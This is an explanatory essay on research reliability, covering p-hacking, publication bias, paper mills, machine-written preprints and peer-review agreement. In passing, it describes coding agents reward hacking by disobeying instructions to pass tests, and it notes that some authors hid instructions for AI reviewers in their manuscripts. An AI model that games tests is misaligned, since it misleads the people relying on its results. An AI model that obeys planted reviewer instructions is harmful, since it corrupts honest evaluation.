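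The 5% error rate applies to a single test. If the memory drug does nothing and the researcher runs five independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23.

Tests on the same people usually overlap, so the real figure would be somewhere between 5% and 23%.

Even if each researcher runs only one test, far more than 5% of significant results can be false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. A study's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect that exists.

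| | 80% power | 20% power |
|---|---|---|
| True effects detected, out of 100 | 80 | 20 |
| False positives, out of 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Share of significant results that are false | 45/125 = 36% | 45/65 = 69% |

Studies often have low statistical power. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) combined 44 reviews of published studies in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 24% and showed no sign of improving over the period, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had called for more powerful studies in 1962.

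Selecting results for significance also exaggerates effects when studies are small. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference has to be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, compared with 0.20 for groups of 200. If the true difference is 0.20, every significant result in the right direction from the smaller study is at least three times the true size. This is a regressional effect, which can occur without misconduct.

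### Publication bias and p-hacking

*Publication bias* is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than other results. *P-hacking* is trying several analyses and reporting those that reach significance. Suppose 20 laboratories each test a useless drug once. On average, one gets a significant result, and if only that laboratory publishes, the misleading record comes from publication bias. If a single laboratory analyses its data in 20 ways and reports only the significant result, the cause is p-hacking. The published paper may look the same in both cases. Publishing every study would solve publication bias, but preventing p-hacking requires researchers to commit to their analysis in advance. P-hacking differs from fabrication because the data are real.

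The clearest evidence of publication bias comes from comparing all the trials carried out with those that were published. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that De Vries and colleagues did this for antidepressants and found that 98% of positive trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. At those rates, if half of all trials were positive, about two thirds of published trials would be positive.

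P-hacking is harder to detect because rejected analyses leave no record. In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) looked for traces of it in 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. They inferred that economists had chosen specifications that turned near misses into significant results, and that this accounted for 10% to 20% of the tests that barely reached significance.

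Rounding weakens this inference. The test statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and journals print both as rounded numbers. A printed estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a statistic of 2, just past the threshold of 1.96, but the unrounded ratio could be anything from 1 to 5. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) reanalysed the economics data and found that most of its tests indicated p-hacking in the rounded numbers, but only one did after correcting for rounding.

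The other problem is that publication bias alone can produce a similar pattern. Suppose unmanipulated test statistics follow a bell curve, and journals print every significant result but only a tenth of the rest. The published statistics will then have one peak at zero and another at the threshold. The original article ruled this out. In *Corrigendum to “Star Wars”*, Roodman, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) accept that it should not have, but they still think it unlikely that publication bias explains the whole pattern. In *Comment on "Star Wars"*, Gorajek and Malin (2021) collected data to check other doubtful assumptions of the method, and their results supported the original conclusions.

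Examining papers before a journal has chosen among them is a better way to separate p-hacking from publication bias. For *Unpacking P-hacking and Publication Bias* (2023), Brodeur and three other economists obtained over 700 manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*. The p-values already bunched below the significance threshold at submission, so the journal's choices cannot fully explain the bunching. Reviewers favoured significant results, but the manuscripts that editors rejected without review had more bunching than those they sent out. These tendencies roughly cancelled out, so peer review barely changed the distribution. De Gendre and Salamanca retested these claims and supported them in *Reproduction Report on “Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias”*.

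Even this study does not isolate p-hacking. An economist who expects a journal to reject a null result may never write it up, so authors had already selected which results to write up before the study saw any manuscripts. But whether authors hide whole studies or only some analyses, they are probably responding to what they think journals will publish.

### How often published findings hold up

The best independent check on a significant result is to repeat the study with new evidence. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the size originally reported. About half the papers (49.3%) replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and followed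 the same pattern as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false, because the new study may have differed in some important way or missed a real effect by chance. Thirteen ways of judging whether replications succeeded gave success rates from 29% to 75%. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, calculate that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion about a single finding. The drop in the typical effect is more informative because it does not depend on judging each paper.

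Results look more robust when other researchers reanalyse the original data. Brodeur et al. (2026) reanalysed papers in economics and political science from journals that require authors to share data and code. Of the significant estimates, 72% stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of the published one. If authors had obtained most of their results by searching for an unusual specification, other reasonable specifications should have reduced the effects much more. But a reanalysis cannot detect a lucky sample or similar studies that were never published. Selection among studies may therefore matter more in these fields than selection among analyses.

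### How poor methods can spread without cheating

Researchers have known about low statistical power for decades, and Smaldino and McElreath think it persists partly because of selection. Students learn methods from their supervisors, and supervisors who publish more train more of the next generation's professors. If careless methods produce more papers, they will spread even if everyone who uses them believes they are sound. Hiring seems to favour output. Newly hired evolutionary biologists at France's national research organisation, the CNRS, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

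Smaldino and McElreath tested the logic in a simulation of 100 laboratories, with these assumptions:

1. One new hypothesis in ten is true.
2. Journals publish every positive new result and no negative ones.
3. Effort, e, ranges from 1 to 100. More effort lowers the false-positive rate but slows the laboratory down.
4. In each round an old laboratory closes. A new one copies the methods of the most successful of ten laboratories chosen at random, with occasional small changes.

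With power W, the false-positive rate is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e),

and the chance that a laboratory starts a study in a given round is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.

The laboratories begin with W = 0.8 and e = 75, which sets α at the usual 5%. If power stays at 0.8, these formulas give the following output over 100 rounds.

| Effort | False-positive rate (%) | True findings published | False findings published | Share false (%) |
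|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36 |
| 15 | 20 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69 |
| 1 | 67 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88 |

In the simulation, the least careful laboratory published nearly nine times as many papers as the most careful one, so others copied it. Effort fell towards its minimum, and eventually most published findings were false. Replication slowed the decline, but effort collapsed even when half of all studies were replications and a failed replication took away 100 times the credit the original laboratory had gained from the finding. This happened because some careless laboratories always escaped checking and ended up with the most credit.

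*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kohrt rebuilt the simulation from its written description without first looking at the code. The main result held, but comparing the two versions exposed a programming error. When laboratories could choose how often to replicate, their choice had no effect in the original program. With the error fixed, laboratories replicated more and more, until replication made up nearly all their work, because journals in the model always publish replications. The laboratories did these replications carelessly. Once effort had fallen far enough, testing new hypotheses became more rewarding than replicating, and replication declined again. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction and kept their conclusions.

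The model favours careless laboratories by assuming that cutting effort leaves their statistical power unchanged. As the table shows, they therefore publish more true findings as well as more false ones. Smaldino and McElreath defend the assumption about power by supposing that researchers expect their hypotheses to be true and choose methods that will confirm them. In many experiments, though, careless measurement adds noise that hides real effects, which would leave a laboratory with fewer papers.

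### When selection favours careful laboratories

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed this assumption and added another. In their model, effort lowers the rate of true positives as well as false ones, and it also helps a laboratory choose better hypotheses. The probability that a hypothesis is true is

P(T) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e,

where b₀ is the rate with no extra effort and b₁ is the rate that unlimited effort approaches. With b₀ = 0.01 and b₁ = 0.25, a laboratory at e = 1 picks a true hypothesis 1% of the time, and one at e = 5 does so about 20% of the time.

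As before, poor methods took over in simulations where all laboratories had only weak hypotheses (1% true), and also where all had strong ones (25% true) without having to work for them. But when laboratories had to work to find the strong hypotheses, effort rose and the false-positive rate stayed close to 4%, the lowest level the methods allowed. A laboratory that cut its effort slightly would pick more false hypotheses but still test them well enough to reject most, so it would publish less.

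This model does not guarantee good science either. The careless outcome remains stable, so a field that starts with low enough effort will stay there. With the values above and no replication, the careful outcome also disappears if the lowest achievable false-positive rate is above 8%. Better theory or a little replication makes the careful outcome stable over a wider range. Stewart and Plotkin's forecast is therefore much less gloomy, even though the reward for positive results is the same. Which forecast applies depends on whether reading and theory really help people in a field guess right, which neither model estimates from data.

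### Trials that name their outcome in advance

If the publication rule causes the excess of positive results, changing the rule should reduce that excess. Clinical trials offer one test of this. A heart trial can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure, so a researcher who chooses the primary outcome after seeing the data has several chances to get a positive result. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov asks researchers to declare their primary outcome publicly.

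*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which their investigators might once have presented as the main result.

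Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so new drugs were not facing tougher comparisons. Unpublished null results would have made the later trials look more positive, not less. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the NHLBI had become much more involved in running trials. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the effect of registration cannot be separated from the effects of these other changes. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had also started before 2000, so registration can hardly have shaped their original designs, though it may have stopped their investigators from switching outcomes in the write-up. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study cannot establish a cause.

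Later figures suggest that 8% is unusually low, even for very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), 33 of 120 such trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. That study has no comparison from before registration, so it cannot show how much the rule matters.

Evidence from economics suggests that preregistration reduces p-hacking only if it is specific. GLO's *Do pre-registration and pre-analysis plans reduce p-hacking and publication bias* summarises a study by Brodeur and colleagues of 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Preregistered studies showed about as much p-hacking as others, but those that also had a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. A researcher who registers only an intention to study income can still choose among many ways to measure and analyse it.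 More careful economists may also be more likely to write complete plans, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

### Papers accepted before the results exist

A *Registered Report* removes the reward for significance more completely. Reviewers judge the question and methods before data collection, and the journal then commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025).

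In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared results for the first hypothesis in 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results were positive in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Authors choose whether to submit a Registered Report, which could explain part of the gap. Guaranteed publication is most valuable to someone who expects a null result, such as a psychologist rechecking a famous finding they doubt. This self-selection could account for a low rate of positive results among Registered Reports, but it doesn't easily explain the 96% rate in the ordinary literature. Even if every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, studies with 90% power would give positive results only 90% of the time. A complete and honest record would reach 96% only if nearly all hypotheses were true and nearly all studies had higher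 power than psychologists usually achieve. Something must be keeping negative results out of the ordinary literature or turning them into positive ones.

Other comparisons found smaller differences. According to *Preregistration in practice* (2023), Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered psychology papers and 79% of others, and Toth and colleagues found 48% and 66%. Both comparisons included studies with ordinary preregistration, which does not guarantee publication, so some null results may still have gone unpublished.

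The stricter format does not seem to make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared Registered Reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and overall quality, and no different in novelty or creativity. The higher ratings may arise because careful researchers are more likely to choose the format, though half of the comparisons reduced this problem by using papers that shared a journal or a main author. A journal could settle much of the question by offering early acceptance to a random half of its suitable proposals.

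### Does pressure to publish make results less reliable?

Critics of research evaluation often blame its failures on pressure to publish. Fanelli (2010), in *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?*, found some support for this in the United States, where papers were more likely to report positive results if their corresponding authors worked in states that produced more academic papers per person.

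*Meta-assessment of bias in science* (Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis, 2017), a much larger study, later found the opposite. It collected 3,042 meta-analyses from all disciplines. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies on one question, so it can show whose results are larger than others'. Authors in countries that pay cash bonuses for papers, such as China, did not exaggerate effects more than others. Authors in countries that fund universities by performance, such as Australia and Norway, exaggerated less, as did the most productive and most cited last authors, who in many fields head the laboratory.

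Countries with publication incentives may also have better trained scientists, but Fanelli and colleagues got very similar results when they looked only at authors in the United States. They suggest that productive authors may be better scientists. Their result is hard to reconcile with the simulation, in which careless laboratories publish the most. The two would be consistent only if careless methods had already spread to nearly every laboratory, leaving little difference between them, or if skill and money mattered far more than carelessness.

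The study compares authors with others who worked on the same question, so it would miss any exaggeration they all shared because they needed significant results to publish. The largest bias it did find was that smaller studies reported larger effects. Study size explained about 27% of the variation in results, while no other bias pattern explained more than 1.2%. A significance threshold would produce this pattern, because a small study can pass it only with a large effect, but researchers also have legitimate reasons to design small studies around effects they expect to be large.

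Fanelli and colleagues found more exaggeration among early-career researchers, who often have the most to gain from another paper. These researchers also have the least experience, so the finding does not establish that pressure to publish is the cause. There is good evidence that a publication rule favouring significance distorts the literature, but only weak evidence that extra pressure to publish makes the distortion worse.

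### The significance threshold and the five conditions

The first two conditions clearly hold. A p-value below 0.05 is not the same thing as a true finding, and the antidepressant trials show that publication depends heavily on the result.

The third is harder to assess because the pressure is so old. The statistician Theodore Sterling reported in 1959 that 97% of the papers using significance tests in four psychology journals had positive results. No comparable record exists from before the convention took hold, and positive results could hardly have become much more common in psychology afterwards. The comparison between stronger and weaker pressure therefore has to come from Registered Reports, where the difference is large.

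Replications supply the independent measure that the fourth condition requires. They show that published effects are much less reliable and much smaller than their statistical significance suggests. The replication rate did not change significantly across papers from 2009 to 2018, and replications do not show that research has become less reliable over time. Similarly, the coding benchmark scores overstated the agents' ability, but the agents were not getting worse.

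Small samples and unlikely hypotheses are rival causes under the fifth condition, since they would produce false positives even if journals published everything. But then the null results would be published too, and readers could see how often an effect failed to appear. Poor statistical training cannot explain why p-values bunch on the favourable side of an arbitrary threshold, or why results change so much when journals promise to publish them whatever they show. Each of these findings has weaknesses, from rounding to self-selection, but the weaknesses differ, and no single rival cause explains all the findings. Neither Australia's funding formula nor Italy's citation rules left comparable evidence of unreliable research.

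## Paper mills and machine-written papers

Some customers of paper mills buy a whole manuscript, and others buy a place in the author list of someone else's paper. Many are doctors whose hospitals expect publications before a promotion but give them little time or training for research. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting other people write their papers, or writing papers for others. The question also covers ghostwriting for a friend, so the share who had paid a mill was probably lower.

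### Brokers, editors and journals

A fabricated paper doesn't help a doctor until a journal publishes it, so some mills work through *brokers*, who connect the producers of papers with journals. One broker, ARDA, lists on its website the journals in which it can guarantee publication. Using archived copies of the site, Richardson and colleagues found that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. In total, 188 journals appeared on it at some point, including one on HIV/AIDS care that published an article about roasting hazelnuts. Of the 188, 17 were probably *hijacked*, meaning that a mill had taken control of a once legitimate journal.

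ARDA's list also shows that its customers are paying for publication in indexed journals. Many institutions give credit only for articles in journals indexed by a major database such as Scopus. Scopus later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all Scopus journals. In May 2021, ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its site and then replaced them with new ones.

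Mills may also get help from inside a respectable journal. *PLOS ONE*, a large general journal, names the editor who handled each paper, so Richardson and colleagues could count how many of each editor's acceptances the journal later retracted. It had published 276,956 articles and retracted 702, or about 0.25%. At that rate, an editor who accepted 100 papers would have 0.25 retractions on average, and the chance of five or more would be below 1 in 100,000. The actual test allowed for changes in the retraction rate over time and for the number of editors, 18,329. They ran the same test on papers with comments on PubPeer, a website where scientists mostly report problems in published work.

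The 45 flagged editors made up 0.25% of the total and handled 1.3% of all articles, but 30.2% of the retracted ones. One group of editors, active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another, and the journal has retracted more than half of the papers they accepted.

The 30.2% figure exaggerates the contrast, because editors were flagged partly for having many retractions. A journal that finds one suspicious paper may also check everything else its editor accepted, which would concentrate the known retractions further. The test cannot distinguish corrupt editors from careless ones, but carelessness does not explain why a group of editors kept handling each other's papers. Richardson and colleagues could not tell whether a mill was paying the editors or they were exchanging favours.

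### How fast the trade is growing

Richardson and colleagues looked for mass-produced papers by linking those that share an image. If two papers present the same image as the result of different experiments, at least one is wrong. The papers in each linked cluster nearly always appeared at about the same time and with the same few publishers, as expected if mills reuse a bank of images and place their papers in batches. Publishers had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 papers in the network.

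To estimate growth, Richardson and colleagues combined lists of suspected mill papers that specialists had compiled, mostly by searching for content that papers unexpectedly share. The number of suspected papers doubled every 1.5 years (about 59% growth a year), while the number of all papers doubled every 15 years (about 5% a year). They projected these trends forward from 2020, so the rapid growth began before chatbots could write papers.

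Their lists contain 32,786 papers, a small number compared with the 5.6 million articles published in 2020. But experts believe most mill papers have escaped detection, and some publishers report that up to one in seven submissions probably comes from a mill. Incomplete detection also makes the growth rate uncertain, because if more people search for mill papers each year, they will find more even if the mills' output stays the same. Richardson and colleagues accept that large-scale fraud may always have existed.

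A comparison within RNA biology helps to distinguish differences in fraud from differences in scrutiny. In six related subfields, journals corrected ordinary errors in 1.5% to 2.5% of papers, which suggests that readers check these subfields about equally closely. Yet the retraction rate was about 0.1% for papers on CRISPR gene editing and peaked at around 4% for papers on long noncoding RNAs. Differences in scrutiny cannot easily explain this fortyfold gap. Because the comparison is between subfields, it does not confirm the growth rate.

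### Formulaic papers from open health data

A mill can produce papers from real data instead of fabricating it. NHANES, a US health and nutrition survey, recruits around 10,000 people every two years, and anyone can download the results. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how a group can build a table of the variables and search it for significant correlations, without starting from a hypothesis. The latest survey has over 700 variables, which form about 245,000 pairs. Even if no two variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would have a p-value below 0.05.

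In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition, and found 341 in 147 journals.

| Period | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | about 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

Up to 2020, 2 of 25 papers had a primary author in China, compared with 292 of 316 from 2021 onwards. Suchak and colleagues suggest the change may reflect different incentives in China or the work of a few very productive groups. Chatbots cannot explain the first jump, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. Free software for extracting NHANES data already existed by then.

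Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers linking it to factors from vitamin D to poor dental health. Suchak and colleagues corrected for 28 tests using the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which is strict because it allows for any dependence between tests, and only 13 of the results stayed significant. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction would have kept all 28, since every p-value was below 0.05. But both methods, used this way, count only the published tests, and nobody knows how many other tests went unpublished.

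Thirteen of the 28 p-values fell between 0.02 and 0.05. About four would fall in that range if every association were real and each study had 80% power, and about 17 if none were real. Many of the weaker associations are therefore probably false, or the best result from several analyses.

Other papers repeat questions already answered with the same survey. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* counted NHANES papers with the same factor and outcome as another paper. The count rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Three factor-outcome pairs appeared in six papers each. Reusing the same survey adds much less than a replication on new people would.

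Some journals now screen for such papers. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) sets out steps for recognising formulaic submissions, which have reportedly overwhelmed some journals. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* sets rules for papers based on open datasets, partly to prevent duplicates and the misuse of statistics.

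### Machine-written submissions in 2026

arXiv is the largest server for *preprints*, papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took about eight years and the next took two. The latest month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

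These counts do not show how many papers a machine wrote, or how many are bad. AI can speed up real research, and it helps people who find it hard to write in English. Kusumegi (2025) collected about 2.1 million preprints from three servers. *LLMs' impact on science*, a news report on that study, says that once authors with Asian names at Asian institutions started using AI, their submissions rose by over 40% at arXiv and nearly doubled at the other two servers. Some of them had presumably done sound research that they had struggled to write up.

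Language models also make poor papers harder to recognise. According to Data & Society, a research institute, an experienced moderator could often reject a hopeless paper at a glance because its author clearly did not know the field's literature or methods. A language model can supply the right vocabulary and references for a paper that contributes nothing to the field.

In 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that had not passed peer review. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain invented references or other obvious signs of unchecked AI output (Semafor, *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals*, 2026). The ban catches careless authors but misses those who remove these signs from a paper that has no substance.

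Since 1 October, nobody may submit more than two papers a month to arXiv. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors, so large collaborations can take turns. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on the moderators' time instead of on how much science people do. arXiv still received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and the daily average rose only from about 1,345 to 1,355. One month of data is not enough to tell whether the cap slowed the growth.

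In *What is biology research for?*, Blekhman (2026) argues that such measures treat only the symptoms. Biologists do research to explain living systems, improve health, build shared resources, train scientists and keep the public's trust. A paper used to be rough evidence of progress on at least one of these goals because it took work to produce. Now a plausible paper can take a day to produce, and the research it describes may not exist. On this account, the proxy fails because papers have become easy to produce, even if the pressure to publish has not increased.

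Blekhman answers the objection that bad papers are nothing new by saying that even a marginal paper used to require some real engagement with science. This is doubtful for mill papers, which were cheap to produce even before chatbots. Bresnahan (2026), in *LLMs and the work of science*, accepts that fluent text can hide weak research but thinks paper counts were always a poor measure of scientific contribution. Blekhman also concedes that the surge has been smaller in biology than in other fields, because experiments still take time, but expects biology's surge to grow.

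Blekhman's claim that AI has broken the proxy "completely" is too strong where other records exist. A convincing report of a clinical trial is easy to write, but also faking the registry entry and the patients' records is harder. Committees would have to check those records, though, and Blekhman predicts that many will rely on journal prestige instead.

### When claims outrun checking

Lei You, Lele Cao and Iryna Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model a journal or conference that receives more claims than its reviewers can check. Each paper has a true value T. A reviewer who checks the evidence sees T, while one who relies on appearances sees T + Δ, where the error Δ averages zero and is independent of T. If reviewers check with probability q, the model gives the score as

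S = T + (1 − q)Δ.

How much they can check depends on *verification pressure*,

Λ = R × C / B,

where R is the number of claims per year, C is the cost of a decisive check and B is the reviewers' yearly capacity. If Λ is at most 1, they can check everything. Above that, claims outrun checking and q = 1/Λ. The cost C is the effort divided by how decisive the evidence is, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a ten-hour check that is only half decisive costs 20.

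The correlation between score and true value is then

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r),

where r is the variance of the error divided by the variance of true value. It rises when authors learn to exploit appearances, or when a field matures and the real differences between papers shrink. Suppose that r = 3 and that reviewers can check 1,000 papers a year.

| Papers submitted | Share checked (%) | Correlation in the model | Correlation if each paper is either checked or not |
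|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 4,000 | 25 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The last column corrects an inconsistency between the formula for S, which combines a check and an impression in every score, and the written description, in which reviewers check only some papers. Under that description, (1 − q) should replace (1 − q)² in the formula for ρ, and the correlation falls sooner.

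The model also covers how researchers respond. Each divides a unit of effort between sound work, e, and appearances, 1 − e, to maximise

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e).

Here f is the reward for sound work, with diminishing returns, and γ is the return on appearances when nobody checks. Researchers put all their effort into appearances once (1 − q)γ is at least f′(0), the return on the first bit of sound work. AI makes this more likely by increasing the number of claims, which lowers q, and by making polish easier to produce, which raises γ.

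Lei You and colleagues call this collapse inevitable if reviewing capacity stays fixed while claims and the ease of mimicry grow exponentially. But more claims alone would not cause it. If f′(0) = 2 and γ = 1, researchers do some sound work even if nobody checks anything. If γ is 2.5 instead, they stop doing sound work once q falls to 0.2, when reviewers can check only one claim in five. Nobody has estimated these quantities for a real conference, and the model leaves out any wish to get the right answer for its own sake.

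Lei You and colleagues propose using AI to check evidence, for instance by rerunning a paper's code, instead of imitating human reviews. An AI that predicts reviewers' scores adds no checking and gives authors something new to exploit. Some authors have already hidden instructions for AI reviewers in their manuscripts. The proposal also includes thorough audits of a random sample of accepted papers. However, AI checks may not save as much labour as the proposal assumes. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, writes that using such tools and evaluating their output takes more human effort.

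### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematicians can leave much of the checking to a computer. Once somebody has written a proof in a formal language, a program called a *proof checker*, such as Lean, can test whether each step follows from axioms and earlier results. A decisive check then takes very little effort, so verification pressure can stay low even if thousands of proofs arrive.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Many came with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others, according to a Chinese news report (金融界, *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文*, 2026).

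A proof checker settles whether a formal statement is true. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims, but that usually takes much less reading than the proof. The checker does not measure importance. Lean would accept a million correct sums, so a university that paid for each checked theorem would soon receive many trivial ones. This objection applies less to OpenAI's release because it concerned existing unsolved problems. Somebody had considered the questions worth asking before anyone knew the answers, as with Registered Reports.

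Mathematicians still disagree about the value of OpenAI's maths release. Those advising the company called it "the beginning, not the completion", as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026). A campaign group of professional mathematicians objected that nobody had asked for the work and called for a science centred on human understanding. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) covered a related, earlier dispute from August. OpenAI vouched for the correctness of its results, but critics wanted it to follow the same academic standards as everyone else, a complaint that a proof checker cannot settle.

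### Conditions met and missed

Institutions reward papers in indexed journals, and the number of suspected mill papers is rising. The shared images are good independent evidence that many of these papers do not report real research, so fabricated papers meet the fourth condition. They only partly meet the third condition, because Richardson and colleagues did not compare places or periods with stronger and weaker publication requirements.

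The NHANES papers multiplied from 2022, after China told its universities in 2020 to stop paying publication bonuses. That timing fits papers becoming easier to produce better than it fits stronger rewards for publishing, although hospitals may have kept promotion rules that reward publishing. The redundant papers suggest that output grew faster than knowledge, but they do not show that health research as a whole got worse.

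Machine-written submissions do not currently meet the fourth condition. The doubling at arXiv is in the number of papers, and that number would be the same if the average paper had improved.

### Is fraud specification gaming?

Specification gaming satisfies the literal terms of a task, whereas selling authorship breaks the rules of research. By that definition, the formulaic NHANES papers are a better example than fabricated papers, because they use real data and may break no rule. AI researchers are less strict, and use the term reward hacking even when a coding agent disobeys an explicit instruction, since the agent is rewarded for whatever the tests accept. Similarly, a promotion committee that counts papers without reading them gives a bought paper the same credit as an honest one.

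Weak enforcement is a serious rival explanation. Richardson and colleagues compare science to a public goods game, in which everyone benefits from a common pool and people stop contributing if nobody punishes those who only take. They found that publishers had retracted 28.7% of the suspected mill papers they could trace. China's National Health Commission disclosed only 28 cases of misconduct, including paper trading, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Suppose a promotion is worth $10,000 to a doctor and a paper costs $1,000. If the only penalty for a retraction is losing the promotion, the doctor gains on average from buying the paper unless the chance of retraction is above 90%.

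A doctor with no interest in research wants a paper because of the publication requirement, not because enforcement is weak. ARDA's changing list suggests that demand follows whatever institutions count. But the requirement alone does not explain why retractions are much more common in some RNA subfields than in others, where scientists presumably face similar career rewards. Differences in how easily people can fake the work and get away with it probably help explain that gap. If journals caught more fabrication but hospitals kept the requirement, some buyers would probably switch to formulaic papers, which are legal.

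## Grant and conference peer review

Reformers who want to replace metrics usually want experts to read the work instead. Peer review also has serious failures, but most of the documented ones can occur without anyone gaming the system. Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, and from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

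### How much reviewers disagree

NIH asks a few reviewers to score each application, and a panel then discusses the better ones. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied this procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than two reviewers' scores for different applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses they found into a score.

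Discussion increased agreement among reviewers on the same panel but not between panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels.

All 25 applications had won funding, either at the first attempt or after revision, which makes the result hard to interpret. The usual measure of agreement is *inter-rater reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. For the average of n reviewers it is

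reliability = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance of error / n).

Suppose the variance between proposals is 1 and the variance of error is 2. One reviewer then has a reliability of 0.33. If somebody removes all but the best proposals and the variance between them falls to 0.1, the same reviewer's reliability falls to 0.05, even though the reviewer judges just as well as before. Statisticians call this *range restriction*.

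Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed how much estimates of reviewer reliability can depend on which applications are included. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three, and the second figure is good by a common rule of thumb. When they kept only the better-scoring applications, their estimate fell to exactly zero for any group smaller than about the top 69%. They conclude that an estimate of zero from funded applications alone is not evidence that peer review is arbitrary.

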